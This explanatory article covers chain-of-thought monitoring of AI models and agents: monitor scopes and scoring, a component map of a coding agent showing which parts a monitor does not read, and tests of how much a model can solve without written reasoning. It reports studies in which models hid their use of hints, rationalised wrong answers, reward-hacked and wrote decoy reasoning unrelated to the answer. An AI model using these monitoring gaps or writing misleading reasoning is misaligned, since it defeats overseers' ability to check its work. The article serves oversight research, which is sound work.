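# Keeping AI oversight on the reasoning that matters when it leaves the monitored channels

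## What a model computes, what it writes, and what a monitor reads

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token at a time. A token can be a short word, a fragment of a longer word, a digit or a punctuation mark. Software splits a user's question into tokens and turns each one into a long list of numbers, which the network passes through a stack of layers. Each layer revises the list by multiplying and adding, and mixes in information from earlier tokens. The numbers the network computes along the way are called activations. After the last layer, the network converts the final list into a probability for each token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one. One pass through all the layers, which produces one token, is called a forward pass.

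People can read a model's tokens but cannot read its activations directly, because each layer produces thousands of unlabeled numbers per token. Most oversight of AI systems relies on this difference, so it matters how much of a model's work passes through tokens rather than staying in the activations.

### How written text becomes working memory

Once the software has picked a token, it adds that token to the input, and the next forward pass starts from the longer text. Information only moves up through the model's layers. Layer 30 can use what layer 29 computed for this token or an earlier one, but layer 5 can use a result that first appeared at layer 30 only if the model writes that result as a token and reads it back in at the first layer.

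Suppose each locker in a row holds a slip with the number of another locker, and a model is asked where it ends up after following 300 slips. No step can start until the previous one has finished. If the model's stack of layers can follow at most 20 slips in one pass, the model can't reach the answer in that pass, but it can follow a few slips, write down the number of the locker it has reached, and continue from there. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) calls this use of text "working memory". In the Transformer, the design behind nearly all frontier models when the paper was written, any long enough chain of dependent steps has to pass through the written text at some point. The working a model writes before it acts or answers is called its chain of thought (CoT).

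How much a model can compute in one pass depends on its design. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI built part of GPT-6 Astra, the frontier model it released in September 2026, with looped layers, which run several times before the model outputs a token. Loops increase a model's opaque serial depth, the length of the longest chain of steps it can complete without producing readable text along the way.

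Researchers first got models to write a CoT by asking them to think out loud, which improved the answers. But such a CoT is ordinary output, and a chat model's training pushes all its output towards looking helpful and harmless. Reasoning models are instead trained by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes a CoT and an answer, and training strengthens whatever led to high-scoring answers. In the strict form of this procedure, developers grade only the answer. Korbak and colleagues point out that training then shapes the CoT much as it shapes the activations, only through its usefulness to the answer. The CoT can therefore contain things that a graded answer would not, such as a plan to cheat.

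### What an agent adds

A model on its own only emits tokens. Engineers let it do work by putting it inside a harness, the software that gives it tools, files, memory and sometimes other models to call. When the model writes a tool call, such as a command to run a program or search a folder, the harness carries it out and adds the result to the model's input. The model reads the result, writes more and calls another tool, and may repeat this for hours. Many harnesses also let it save notes and look them up later.

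The record of a run can include the instructions, the CoT, the tool calls and their results, the stored files and the final answer, but it usually leaves out the activations. Work moves between these places for ordinary reasons. An agent that has to average 10,000 sales figures could add them up in its CoT, but it will almost certainly write a five-line script instead. The addition then happens inside the program that runs the script, so a monitor that reads only the CoT misses it, even though nobody has hidden anything.

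### Why overseers came to read the chain of thought

Early evidence for CoT monitoring came from reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in how its work is graded. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues had GPT-4o read the CoT of OpenAI's o3-mini while it worked on coding tasks. They found that this can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone, even though GPT-4o was the weaker model. OpenAI had already made plans that relied on CoT monitoring. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, calls it the company's primary bet for checking how its alignment training carries over to new situations. Pachocki adds that OpenAI hid the CoT of o1-preview, an early reasoning model, from users mainly to protect the CoT from pressure to supervise it.

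The position paper by Korbak and colleagues from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere gives two reasons why reading the CoT should work. The two reasons support very different degrees of trust.

One reason to monitor a model's chain of thought (CoT) is that the model may need it to plan serious harm. The most severe harms, such as sabotage or a model copying itself out of its developer's control, probably require planning, which takes many dependent steps. A Transformer cannot fit those steps into one pass, so some of them must go through the text. The text should be readable, because models learn from human writing and by default use words much as people do. "Chain of Thought Monitorability" calls this combination the externalized reasoning property, meaning that for hard enough tasks the model must use its CoT as working memory, and humans can by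 default understand it.

The paper acknowledges that each step in this argument can fail. Some dangerous actions need little reasoning, and there will be more of them as people give AI systems higher-stakes jobs. The more a model can do in its activations, the fewer tasks require it to write out its reasoning. The property also guarantees only that some of the reasoning appears in writing, so the part that would alarm a reader may be missing. A model could also, in principle, start using words with meanings that no reader can decode.

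The other reason is propensity: models often write out reasoning they could have done silently. Korbak and colleagues cite models that wrote "Let's hack" or "Let's sabotage" just before doing so. A monitor can use this tendency to catch misbehaviour it would otherwise miss. But nothing in the architecture forces models to write such reasoning out, and a training penalty on long CoTs might be enough to weaken the tendency.

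The paper leaves open how much of the monitoring success to date came from necessity and how much from propensity. For an overseer this is perhaps the most awkward gap in the argument, because the answer determines how much a harmless-looking CoT reveals. If the model could not have done the task without writing, a CoT that contains the necessary steps is real evidence about what it did. A model that could have done the task silently might have written the same CoT while doing almost anything.

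### What a monitor sees, and how to score it

A monitor is a person, program or model that reads part of an AI system's activity to detect unwanted behaviour. It is often another AI model. According to METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), AI companies, outside organisations and governments already use such monitors in training, testing and deployment.

A monitor's scope is the material it can read. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied the model, defines three scopes, none of which includes activations. A CoT-only monitor reads the inputs and the chain of thought (CoT). An action-only monitor reads the inputs, the tool calls, their results and the final output. A full-context monitor reads all of these, and OpenAI uses this kind in production for Astra.

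Monitorability is how well a monitor can determine specified facts about a system's behaviour from what it is shown. These facts may be incriminating, such as whether the model cheated, or neutral, such as whether it used a hint. Monitorability depends on both the model and the monitor, so a more explicit model or a more capable monitor will raise it. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) distinguish two ways it can fail. The text may lack the relevant information, or the monitor may be unable to make sense of information that is there. They do not ask for a complete record of the model's thinking, because a monitor doesn't need to see steps it can fill in itself. For example, a model doing long multiplication may not write that 2 × 2 = 4.

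OpenAI's researchers score monitorability with a number they call g-mean²:

g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

The true positive rate is the share of cases with the property that the monitor flags. The true negative rate is the share of cases without it that the monitor does not flag. A monitor that catches 90% of cheating runs and passes 80% of honest ones scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. A monitor that flags every run scores 1 × 0 = 0, and one that never flags any scores 0 × 1 = 0. If one run in a hundred involves cheating, the monitor that never flags any would still be 99% accurate. Other researchers have adopted the score, and *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning and monitorability, uses it as the main measure.

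The score is a poor guide to the workload a monitor creates. Suppose the 0.72 monitor watches 10,000 runs, of which 10 involve cheating. It flags 9 of those 10, along with 1,998 honest runs. Whether so many false alarms are tolerable depends on what happens after a flag. Korbak and colleagues note that a monitor with many false alarms can still be useful where it is easy to have the model try again.

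### What OpenAI's study measured

The most systematic use of the score so far is OpenAI's study *Monitoring Monitorability*, which the company summarised in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025). The researchers built 13 evaluations, with 24 environments in total, using three kinds of test.

In an intervention test, experimenters change something in the model's situation, for example by adding a hint to a question, and check whether the monitor can detect that the change influenced the answer. In a process test, they give the model a problem with only a few valid routes to a solution, such as a mathematics problem that needs a particular theorem, and ask the monitor which steps the model took. In an outcome-property test, they ask the monitor to predict something they can check in the result, such as whether the model's code cheats its grader.

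Intervention tests compare answer rates across many runs, because a single run can't show whether the hint affected the answer. If a model picks answer B in 20% of runs without the hint and in 80% with it, the effect is 60 percentage points. The hint then accounts for about three quarters of the B answers in the hinted runs, but we can't tell which ones. Guan and colleagues estimate the effect from 30 runs with the change and 30 without. With samples that small, roughly half of the questions on which a hint has no effect will appear to show a positive one. The monitor's score then drops because it fails to report an influence that doesn't exist. To correct for this, they now use one part of the runs to choose the questions and the rest to compute the score, and they withhold a result when fewer than 10% of questions qualify. In a test of deliberate underperformance, the correction showed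 that an apparent fall in monitorability late in a training run was noise.

OpenAI reported that monitors with access to the chain of thought (CoT) did substantially better in almost every setting than monitors that saw only actions and final outputs. Longer CoTs were easier to monitor. Giving the monitor more time to reason also helped, and in a comparison on o4-mini, it helped faster when the monitor could read the CoT. But monitorability was very low on Scruples, which tests whether a model's reasoning about pleasing the user is visible.

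A larger model performs more computation for each token it writes, which leaves more room for reasoning in the activations. In the same study, OpenAI's researchers found that a smaller model reasoning at length could come close to a larger one reasoning briefly while being easier to monitor. The smaller model used more computation and was slightly less capable, a tradeoff they call a "monitorability tax". They trained each model in that comparison only once, so the size of this tradeoff is uncertain. Asking a model follow-up questions after it had answered also improved monitoring, especially when the monitor could read both the reply and the CoT behind it.

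Each of these tests covers a single aspect of reasoning in a constructed setting, and OpenAI warns that they may not predict how well monitors catch misbehaviour in real use. They are better suited to comparing models. When OpenAI later ran the suite on GPT-6 Astra, CoT monitorability was lower than for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most CoT lengths, and full-context monitorability was generally lower too. Most of the gap came from shorter CoTs, some of them empty or nearly so. OpenAI describes a "reduced propensity and necessity" to put reasoning into words, which means that both of the reasons in the position paper had weakened.

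Action-only monitorability rose over the same change of model. Some of that gain was an artefact of the tests, but in one case it looks real. In a set of health questions about the influence of a patient's opinion, the experimenters' change to the prompt shifted Astra's answers, while its CoT gave what looked like an independent rationale. However, Astra's final answers acknowledged the influence more often than Sol's had. A monitor that read only the CoT would have missed that evidence.

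Pachocki writes that OpenAI is becoming less able to rely on CoT monitoring, partly because reasoning now blends with tool use and with messages to people and other AIs, and partly because models can now do much more without writing anything down. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) predicts that monitoring will get harder as models become more intelligent. According to *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), OpenAI's internal monitoring now starts with probes on activations, before any model-based reviewer or human responder.

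What a monitor can catch is limited by its coverage, which is how much of the computation that decides an outcome passes, in readable form, through something the monitor reads. Suppose a monitor flags every CoT that contains evidence of misbehaviour and flags nothing else. If 40% of the misbehaving runs leave no such evidence, because the deciding step took place in activations, in a script or in another model, the monitor catches 60% of them. A more capable monitor reading the same CoTs would catch no more. The operator could not detect the problem from the monitor's logs, because every verdict in them would be correct for the text the monitor was given.

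## List every place where the system can compute or store something

A monitor's logs hold only what reached the monitor, so to find gaps, an overseer has to list every part of the system that can affect the outcome and then check which parts the monitor reads. The resulting component map has one row per component, with columns for what it can compute, what it can carry forward to later steps, whether people can read it, and which monitor, if any, reads it.

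The map has to cover the whole system, because adding a harness can give a model abilities it lacks on its own, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) also looks at the whole system, applying safety engineering methods to a coding agent at an AI company to look for risks that tests of the model alone may miss.

### The surfaces overseers already watch

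In May 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Loss of Oversight*, a survey of what overseers rely on. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues drew on interviews with 25 experts from AI developers, government, NGOs and universities, as well as published research and their own analysis. UK AISI's summary, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, lists four oversight surfaces: activations, CoT, external actions, and communication between agents.

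These four surfaces make a good first draft of the list, but they leave out memory, so an overseer who copied only them would have no row for a file of saved notes. When an agent saves a note on Monday and reads it on Thursday, a monitor can see both actions, but other people and programs may be able to edit the file in between. The report's abstract divides the evidence differently, into memory architectures, model behaviour, CoT, activations and circuits, and honesty training.

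UK AISI concludes that current oversight methods largely work on today's systems but depend on properties that future systems may lack. The report describes more than twenty ways oversight could degrade. In another summary, Taylor gives memory as an example. Today's agents store notes and send messages as text, but future ones might store memories as lists of numbers or keep changing their own weights. The report's likelihood ratings are subjective judgements, and the experts disagreed about some of the largest questions, including whether models that reason in activations will replace those that reason in text.

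The report also warns that developers don't routinely track many of these properties, so some oversight could disappear unnoticed. It could also weaken unintentionally. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models, though OpenAI did not intend this. A dated component map at least gives an overseer a record to compare the next version with.

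### A coding agent and its parts

A company's billing software sometimes overcharges customers by a cent. The company gives the bug report to a coding agent, which does the following:

1. It searches a store of old bug reports and code for "invoice rounding" and gets five passages back.
2. It writes and runs a script that recalculates 40,000 old invoices. The script prints one line: 312 totals are wrong, and all 312 invoices include a discount.
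3. It saves its finding in a notes file. The software rounds the total before it applies the discount, and the fix is to swap the two steps.
4. It starts a subagent, a second copy of the model with its own context (the text a model can take in at one time). The subagent checks 60 files for code that uses the rounding function and replies that three places use it, all safe to change.
5. The main agent's context is nearly full, so the harness has the model write a one-page summary and continues from that.
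6. The agent rereads its notes, makes the fix, runs the tests and tells the company that the bug is gone.

The company runs a full-context monitor on the main agent but not on the subagent.

The activations take part in every step and can do a fair amount of work without any text. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* roughly estimates that Astra can solve half of the tasks that take a person 15 to 40 minutes without writing any reasoning. But activations last only as long as the context they belong to, so anything the agent needs after step 5 must be stored somewhere else.

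Tool arguments should have a row separate from the rest of the agent's output because a single argument can contain a whole program. The interpreter that runs the program does the calculation, and by default the agent gets back only what the program prints.

Files, summaries and the retrieval store can all outlast a context, but they differ in what they return. A file returns whatever was written to it, which may include instructions as well as findings. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) describes coding agents that load a project's conventions and working methods from reusable documents. A model writing a summary has to choose what to leave out. A retrieval store also returns only part of what it holds, the few passages that rank highest against the query.

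A subagent has its own activations, CoT and tools, so it needs its own map. A single row for it in the main agent's map is only a placeholder. The harness needs a row too. Zhou and colleagues describe it as the part that orders steps, checks outputs and handles failures. The harness in this example also cuts long tool results to 200 lines, so the model never receives anything after line 200.

Weights can also be a component if they change while people use the system. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative) distinguishes such changes from ordinary memory. A chatbot that recalls a user's name looks it up in its context without changing its weights. But after six months, a coding assistant that learns from every accepted or rejected suggestion would have different weights from the ones its developer evaluated. *Continual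 Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues) describes memory features as already in wide use and weight changes after deployment as still under research. For most agents, then, the weights row will contain only "fixed", but an overseer should still confirm that with the supplier.

### Would changing it change the outcome?

A component belongs on the map if changing only its contents would change the outcome, so the overseer has to choose the outcome first. For example, the coding agent's final message can't affect code the agent has already written, but it could affect whether a manager approves the fix, since it may be the only thing the manager reads.

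The test often needs no experiment, because the harness's code shows whether anything reads a given file. If the code doesn't make that clear, someone has to edit the component and compare many runs with and without the edit.

Components that pass the test either compute, turning their inputs into a new result, or only store, giving back what someone put in. A component that only reports describes a result that is already settled, so changing it has no effect on that result. It is still worth listing, with a label, because monitors often read reports and can mistake them for the work that produced the result.

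When an agent uses a calculator to work out sales tax, the calculator is one of the places where the system computes. Suppose the agent sends it 4,817 × 0.0825 and gets back 397.4025. If someone changed the reply to 297.4025, the tax on the invoice would change too, unless the model noticed the error.

A to-do file is a place where an agent can store its plan. If someone deletes the line "update the tests", an agent that works through the file won't update them. But the deletion has no effect if the agent wrote the list at the start and never opened it again. *The Library Theorem* (2026) makes the point that external stores in general extend a model's reasoning only if the model consults them, and that a model may not do so if it already knows the answer.

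A CoT that a model writes after settling on its answer is harder to classify. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) tested five small models on questions with two possible answers, such as whether a sentence about sport is plausible. Before each model began its CoT, a probe (a simple classifier that reads activations) predicted the answer the model would give. On most tasks the probe scored above 0.9, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When the researchers pushed the activations towards the other answer, the models often switched. One model then supported its new answer by writing that Lionel Messi is a basketball player.

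When Cox and colleagues also replaced the CoT with an ellipsis, the answer changed at most 20% of the time in 18 of the 20 model-task pairs. Answers changed more often when they substituted a CoT with a mistake that pointed to the opposite answer. On a task about spotting anachronisms, every model switched its answer more than half the time, even though writing a CoT improved accuracy least on that task.

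The two versions of the test can give different answers about whether the outcome depends on a CoT. Removing the text shows whether the model needed what it wrote, while substituting other text shows whether the model would have followed something different. A CoT gets a row in the map if substitution changes the outcome. Removal better shows what a monitor learns from a particular CoT, and in most of these cases the monitor would have been reading a report of reasoning done elsewhere.

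The same component can also change roles between tasks. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied two much larger reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. On questions that mostly needed recall, the researchers could read the final answer from the activations well before a monitor could find it in the CoT. On graduate-level science questions, DeepSeek-R1's activations and CoT approached the answer at nearly the same rate. GPT-OSS showed the same pattern less sharply. Stopping the models once the activations showed a confident answer cut up to 80% of the text on the recall questions and 30% on the science questions, with similar accuracy. An overseer therefore can't permanently label an agent's CoT "computes", because on the easy parts of a job it may only report an answer the model has already reached.

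### Whether a notebook can be part of a mind

Philosophers have argued about a similar boundary in people. In *The extended mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) imagine Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes down in a notebook whatever he needs to remember. To visit the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address in his notebook and walks to 53rd Street. Inga, whose memory is healthy, recalls the address and walks there too. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked it up.

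They then imagine Twin Otto, who is physically identical to Otto from the skin inwards but once wrote down 51st Street by mistake, so he walks there instead. This applies the causal test to a person, since changing the notebook while keeping the head the same changes the behaviour. Clark and Chalmers don't extend the mind to everything a person looks up. Otto's notebook qualifies because he nearly always consults it, can easily find what he needs in it, and automatically trusts what he finds. Gertler notes that they make one argument about outside processing, such as a calculator that someone always carries, and a more contentious one about outside beliefs, such as the address in Otto's notebook.

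Adams and Aizawa, in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, reply that affecting a process is different from being part of it. The nerve cells that lead to a muscle make it contract, but they are not part of the muscle. They argue that a process counts as thinking because of its own nature. Thoughts, in their view, have meaning in themselves, while words in a notebook have meaning only by social convention, and the brain processes information differently from the tools people use. In his reply, Clark points out that a single neuron doesn't think either. He and Chalmers were asking when an object becomes part of a larger system that thinks.

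The dispute remains open. Some philosophers have proposed a two-way test, in which changing the part must change what the whole does, and vice versa. Krickel concludes in *Extended Cognition, The New Mechanists' Mutual Manipulability Criterion* that this test alone can't settle the dispute.

An overseer can use the causal test even if Adams and Aizawa are right that Otto's notebook is not part of his mind. Otto would still walk to the wrong street if someone altered the notebook, so anyone trying to predict where he will go has to read it. Engineers such as Zhou and colleagues already use the extended mind idea to think about agent design without committing themselves to its stronger claims about minds.

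One worry from the debate that does apply here is "cognitive bloat" (Gillett et al., 2022), the danger that once the mind can extend beyond the skull, it will include everything with a causal effect. A component map drawn that way would include the power supply, since a power cut would change the coding agent's outcome too. This is why the test is about what a component contains. The power supply affects whether the agent finishes, but it holds no information about which fix the agent will write, so a monitor would learn nothing about the fix by reading it.

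An overseer can also use Clark and Chalmers' conditions to decide which rows to examine first, starting with the components that the agent consults often and trusts without checking. *Memory in the Loop* (2026) turns the conditions into an engineering rule. It treats a store that an agent can reach in about 100 microseconds as eligible to be working memory, and one that takes about 110 milliseconds as an external tool. But an overseer should still include slow stores on the map, because even one that the agent reads only once can determine the outcome.

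### The coding agent's map

Here is the full map for the billing job, where the outcome is the code the agent changes. "Unread" marks what the full-context monitor does not receive.

| Component | What it computes | What it carries forward | Can people read it? | What the monitor reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | Every token, plus any unwritten reasoning | Partial results, until the summary replaces the context | No | **Unread** |
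| CoT | Written steps towards the fix; on easy parts it may only report | Those steps, until the summary | Yes | All of it |
| Visible output | Nothing; it reports the fix | Nothing that affects the code | Yes | All of it |
| Tool arguments | Nothing until a tool runs them | The script, search terms and subagent's instructions | Yes | All of them |
| Interpreter | Recalculates and compares 40,000 invoices | One printed line | Only what the script prints or logs | The printed line; **values inside the script unread** |
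| Files | Nothing; they store | Notes and code, after the job ends | Yes | What the agent opens or writes; **other contents and outside edits unread** |
| Context summary | Nothing once written; the model selects what goes in | One page in place of the earlier record | Yes | The page; **unwritten reasons for leaving things out unread** |
| Retrieval store | Ranks passages against the query | Old bug reports and code, between jobs | Passages, yes; the numbers used for ranking, no | Five passages; **the rest and the ranking unread** |
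| Subagent | Checks 60 files and judges what is safe | A short reply | Its text, yes; its activations, no | The reply; **its CoT, tool calls and activations unread** |
| Weights | No updates during the job | Nothing new from this job | No | Nothing to read while they stay fixed |
| Harness | Cuts tool results and decides when to summarise | Its settings | Yes, as code | The shortened results; **its rules and the missing lines unread** |

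Suppose the subagent's search skipped a folder of old code, where the refund system also uses the rounding function. The agent's fix makes refunds come out wrong, but the company's tests all pass because none of them cover refunds. The monitor has read a sensible CoT, a reassuring reply from the subagent and a clean set of test results. If the reply had mentioned the refund system, the agent would probably have written a different fix, so the subagent passes the causal test. But the evidence of the mistake is in the subagent's tool calls, which nobody sent to the monitor.

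That gap is fairly easy to close, because the tool calls are ordinary text. The company could also make the script print more and have the harness save the lines it cuts. No change to the logs would make the activations readable. Sending the monitor everything else creates another problem, because someone has to decide which signals matter and how to present them. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes this difficulty for human overseers. Taylor recommends that developers keep logs detailed enough to reproduce and investigate worrying behaviour. With such logs, the company could trace the refund error back to the skipped folder even though the monitor missed it.

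## Measure what the model can solve without writing its reasoning

An overseer can't read a model's activations, but can measure how much the model is able to do in them. The overseer stops the model from writing any working, gives it problems of increasing difficulty and finds the point where it starts to fail. The model's no-CoT time horizon is how long a person takes on problems that the model solves half the time without writing any reasoning. A model with a horizon of 20 minutes solves about half of the problems that take a person 20 minutes, writing only the answer.

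The stronger reason for trusting a CoT is that the model needs it to solve the task. The horizon matters because this reason usually doesn't apply to tasks well below it, which the model can solve without a CoT.

### How to run the test

The tester first needs tasks with known human times, preferably from people who were timed while solving them. The choice of people matters because a problem that takes a strong competition student ten minutes might take most adults a day, so the same model would get a much longer horizon if the tester had timed ordinary adults. Each kind of task should also come in short and long versions. If all the short tasks are arithmetic and all the long ones are chess puzzles, the results will partly reflect that the model is worse at chess than at arithmetic.

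Next, the tester has to suppress the written reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, a forum post from September 2026, shows one way. The researchers set Astra's reasoning effort to low and told it to answer from immediate recall, without planning or checking, and to give the final answer as its first token. They used 37 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). In 31 of them, the model answers with a single token. The other six require longer answers, such as programs, which the model can use as working memory because it can refer to line 1 when it writes line 10. The single-token benchmarks are therefore the cleaner measure. The researchers tried only this one prompt style, and a better one might have improved the model's performance.

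The tester then has to check that the model wrote no reasoning. Many providers hide the CoT or show only a summary, and sometimes the summary is missing too. OpenAI's system card for Astra records that AISI received no reasoning summary for up to 80% of the steps in some long simulated cyberattacks. The tester should therefore check the provider's count of reasoning tokens rather than whether any reasoning is visible. In the forum run, that count was zero.

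Some correct answers are luck. On a question with four options, a model that guesses will be right 25% of the time, so the tester rescales the score:

corrected score = (raw score − chance score) / (1 − chance score)

A raw score of 70% becomes (0.70 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.60, and a raw score of 25% becomes zero.

Finally, the tester fits a curve that relates the corrected scores to task time. The forum run used a logistic curve, which has this form:

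success rate = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% horizon, and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the predicted success rate is one half. With h = 20 minutes and k = 0.5, a model would solve two thirds of 5-minute tasks and one third of 80-minute tasks. To see how uncertain h is, the tester redraws the questions at random, repeating some and leaving out others, and fits the curve again. The researchers who tested Astra did this 10,000 times.

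### Astra on competition maths

AISI ran a test of this kind on competition mathematics for Astra's release in September 2026. Astra's time horizon was 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's system card. Astra's looped layers and its pretraining may each account for part of the increase.

AISI cautioned that some of the problems may have been in Astra's training data, which could have inflated its figure. A model that has already seen a 30-minute problem and its solution can answer from memory instead of working it out. This contamination could explain the whole gap between the two models only if it affected Astra far more than Sol, which is possible because a newer model may have trained on newer problems. A tester can guard against contamination by using problems written after the developer collected its training data. AISI also had limited time with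 the model.

In December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported AISI's later results in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*. According to a Chinese news report on the study, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), Astra solved problems estimated to take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the hardest problems earlier models solved were estimated at about 6 minutes. The study's abstract says that many of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI anticipated. AISI's post announcing the study, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), draws the same conclusion from AISI's pre-release testing of models.

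The two rounds' results differ by about ten minutes, which is small compared with the change from earlier models. In each round, Astra's horizon is more than six times as long as that of the models AISI compared it with.

### When the test is too easy

The forum run covered a much wider range of tasks than AISI's, but some of its benchmarks were too easy to find Astra's limits. Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of them, including a lookup task much like the row of lockers. It made no mistakes on that task with chains of up to ten steps, so the benchmark couldn't show at what length Astra would start to fail.

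When a model passes nearly every task, there are hardly any failures to fit a curve to. On the 31 short-answer benchmarks, Astra's estimated horizon was 2.5 hours, with an upper bound far beyond the longest task in the set. The curve was very flat, with k = 0.276. By the formula above, Astra would solve more than a quarter of tasks that take a person 96 hours, without writing any reasoning. That is hard to believe, because in the same run Astra solved only 31% of the sudokus and 15% of the KenKen puzzles, which are number grids with added arithmetic.

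To correct for this, the researchers added ten hypothetical benchmarks with tasks that would take humans 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would score zero on all of them.

| | 31 real benchmarks | With ten hypothetical benchmarks added |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 2.5 hours | 18.7 minutes |
| 95% interval | 13 minutes to far beyond the longest task | 8 minutes to 1 hour |
| 80% horizon | 60 seconds | 1.5 minutes |
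| 95% interval | 5 seconds to 5.5 minutes | 29 seconds to 4.5 minutes |

A reader of the post asked what evidence supported the zeros, since the researchers' own curve didn't predict them. One of the researchers replied that the curve is little use when the model passes almost everything, and that Astra already does badly on some short puzzles, so it would surely fail much longer ones. The median estimate also depends on how many zeros the researchers add and at what lengths, ranging from 13 minutes to 1.6 hours across the variations they tried. When they dropped the saturated benchmarks instead of adding hypothetical ones, they got 9.2 minutes, which is probably too low because it leaves out the tasks Astra is best at. They settled on a range of 8 minutes to 1 hour.

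That range seems fair, but it rests partly on a judgement about tasks that nobody ran. The 80% horizon is more certain. It moved by only half a minute when the researchers added the zeros, because the real benchmarks contain plenty of tasks that take a minute or two. Without writing its reasoning, Astra is therefore fairly reliable on one-minute tasks and inconsistent on tasks of perhaps half an hour.

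To argue that a model must have written its reasoning down, an overseer needs to know how long a task must be before the model rarely succeeds without doing so. Neither number measures this exactly. Even on the curve with the hypothetical benchmarks, Astra's success rate doesn't fall to 10% until tasks are about 16 hours long, well inside the range where the researchers had assumed it was zero. The only real remedy is to collect tasks long enough for the model to fail.

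A single horizon also hides large differences between kinds of task. Sixteen benchmarks still gave usable horizons on their own, with median estimates ranging from 15 seconds for KenKen to 2.6 hours for judging records of another agent's actions. The estimate for competition maths was about 24 minutes, close to AISI's September figure. For someone who oversees a coding agent, code matters more than any of these, and they could build a small test from decisions the agent makes in its work. For the billing agent, one question might be which of four changes to a function would fix the rounding error.

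### Why meaningless text can help

A model can do better on a problem when the problem is followed by meaningless text, such as a row of dots or a count from 1 to 500. Researchers call such text filler tokens.

Filler helps because the model runs every token through its layers, including tokens that mean nothing. While processing the number 47 in a count, the layers can also work on the maths problem that came before, and the model can use the results when it processes later tokens. Filler therefore lets the model do more computation in parallel. But a count from 1 to 500 is the same whatever the model has worked out, so it can't serve as working memory for a longer chain of dependent steps.

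In the forum run, the researchers compared Astra's scores with and without filler, which was a count placed after each question. On competition maths, Astra scored 77.1% without filler. Ten tokens of filler added 2 points, 100 added 9.5 and 500 added 12.4, while 1,000 did no better than 500. On graduate-level science questions, 500 tokens added about 4 points. But on a set of numerical questions about strategic scheming, ten tokens cut the score by 14 points.

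A test with bare questions may therefore understate what a model can do in use. An agent's context is full of log lines, file headers and standard notices, some of which might work as filler, though the forum run only tested counting.

Filler also complicates the removal test for a CoT. If a model's accuracy drops when a tester deletes its CoT, the model may have needed the reasoning in the text or only the extra positions. To find out which, the tester can replace the CoT with the same number of filler tokens. If accuracy recovers, the outcome did not depend on the content of the CoT, so the CoT was not load-bearing text.

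### What a model can do and what it usually does

Because the tester tells the model not to write its reasoning, a time horizon measures the model's ability to solve tasks that way, but not how often it leaves its reasoning unwritten when nobody has asked it to. To measure that, an overseer can run the same tasks with normal settings and count how many CoTs are empty or lack the steps that decided the answer.

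A model's ability to write reasoning that a monitor can use can change separately from how often it does so. In three of OpenAI's test environments, the monitorability gap between Astra and Sol largely closed when OpenAI compared longer CoTs of the same length, so Astra still had the ability but used it less often.

A model can also write a CoT that has nothing to do with its answer. OpenAI asked Astra which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told it to think about anything else. Astra's CoT described sunlight on a wooden desk and a mug near the window, but it answered correctly. Nobody could have worked out from that CoT what the question was or how Astra answered it.

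Models also leave things out without an odd instruction like that one. Much of the evidence comes from experiments that Anthropic ran in 2025 on two older models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1. The researchers gave each model multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. Some hints were fairly neutral, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured option A. Others were more troubling, such as a message that the model had gained unauthorised access to the system, followed by the answer. When a model used a hint, the researchers checked whether its CoT mentioned the hint.

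On average, Claude mentioned the hint 25% of the time and R1 39% of the time. For the group of hints that included unauthorised access, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. The CoTs that left out the hint were on average substantially longer than those that mentioned it, so the models weren't just being brief.

In another experiment, Anthropic trained models in settings that rewarded a wrong answer whenever it matched the hint. The models learned to follow the hint more than 99% of the time, but in most settings they mentioned it less than 2% of the time. They often made up an argument for the wrong answer instead.

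Anthropic cautioned that these questions were too easy to require a CoT. On harder problems, a model might have to write its real reasons. The company had also tried training Claude to rely more on its CoT for difficult maths and coding problems. Claude then mentioned hints more often, but the rate levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another.

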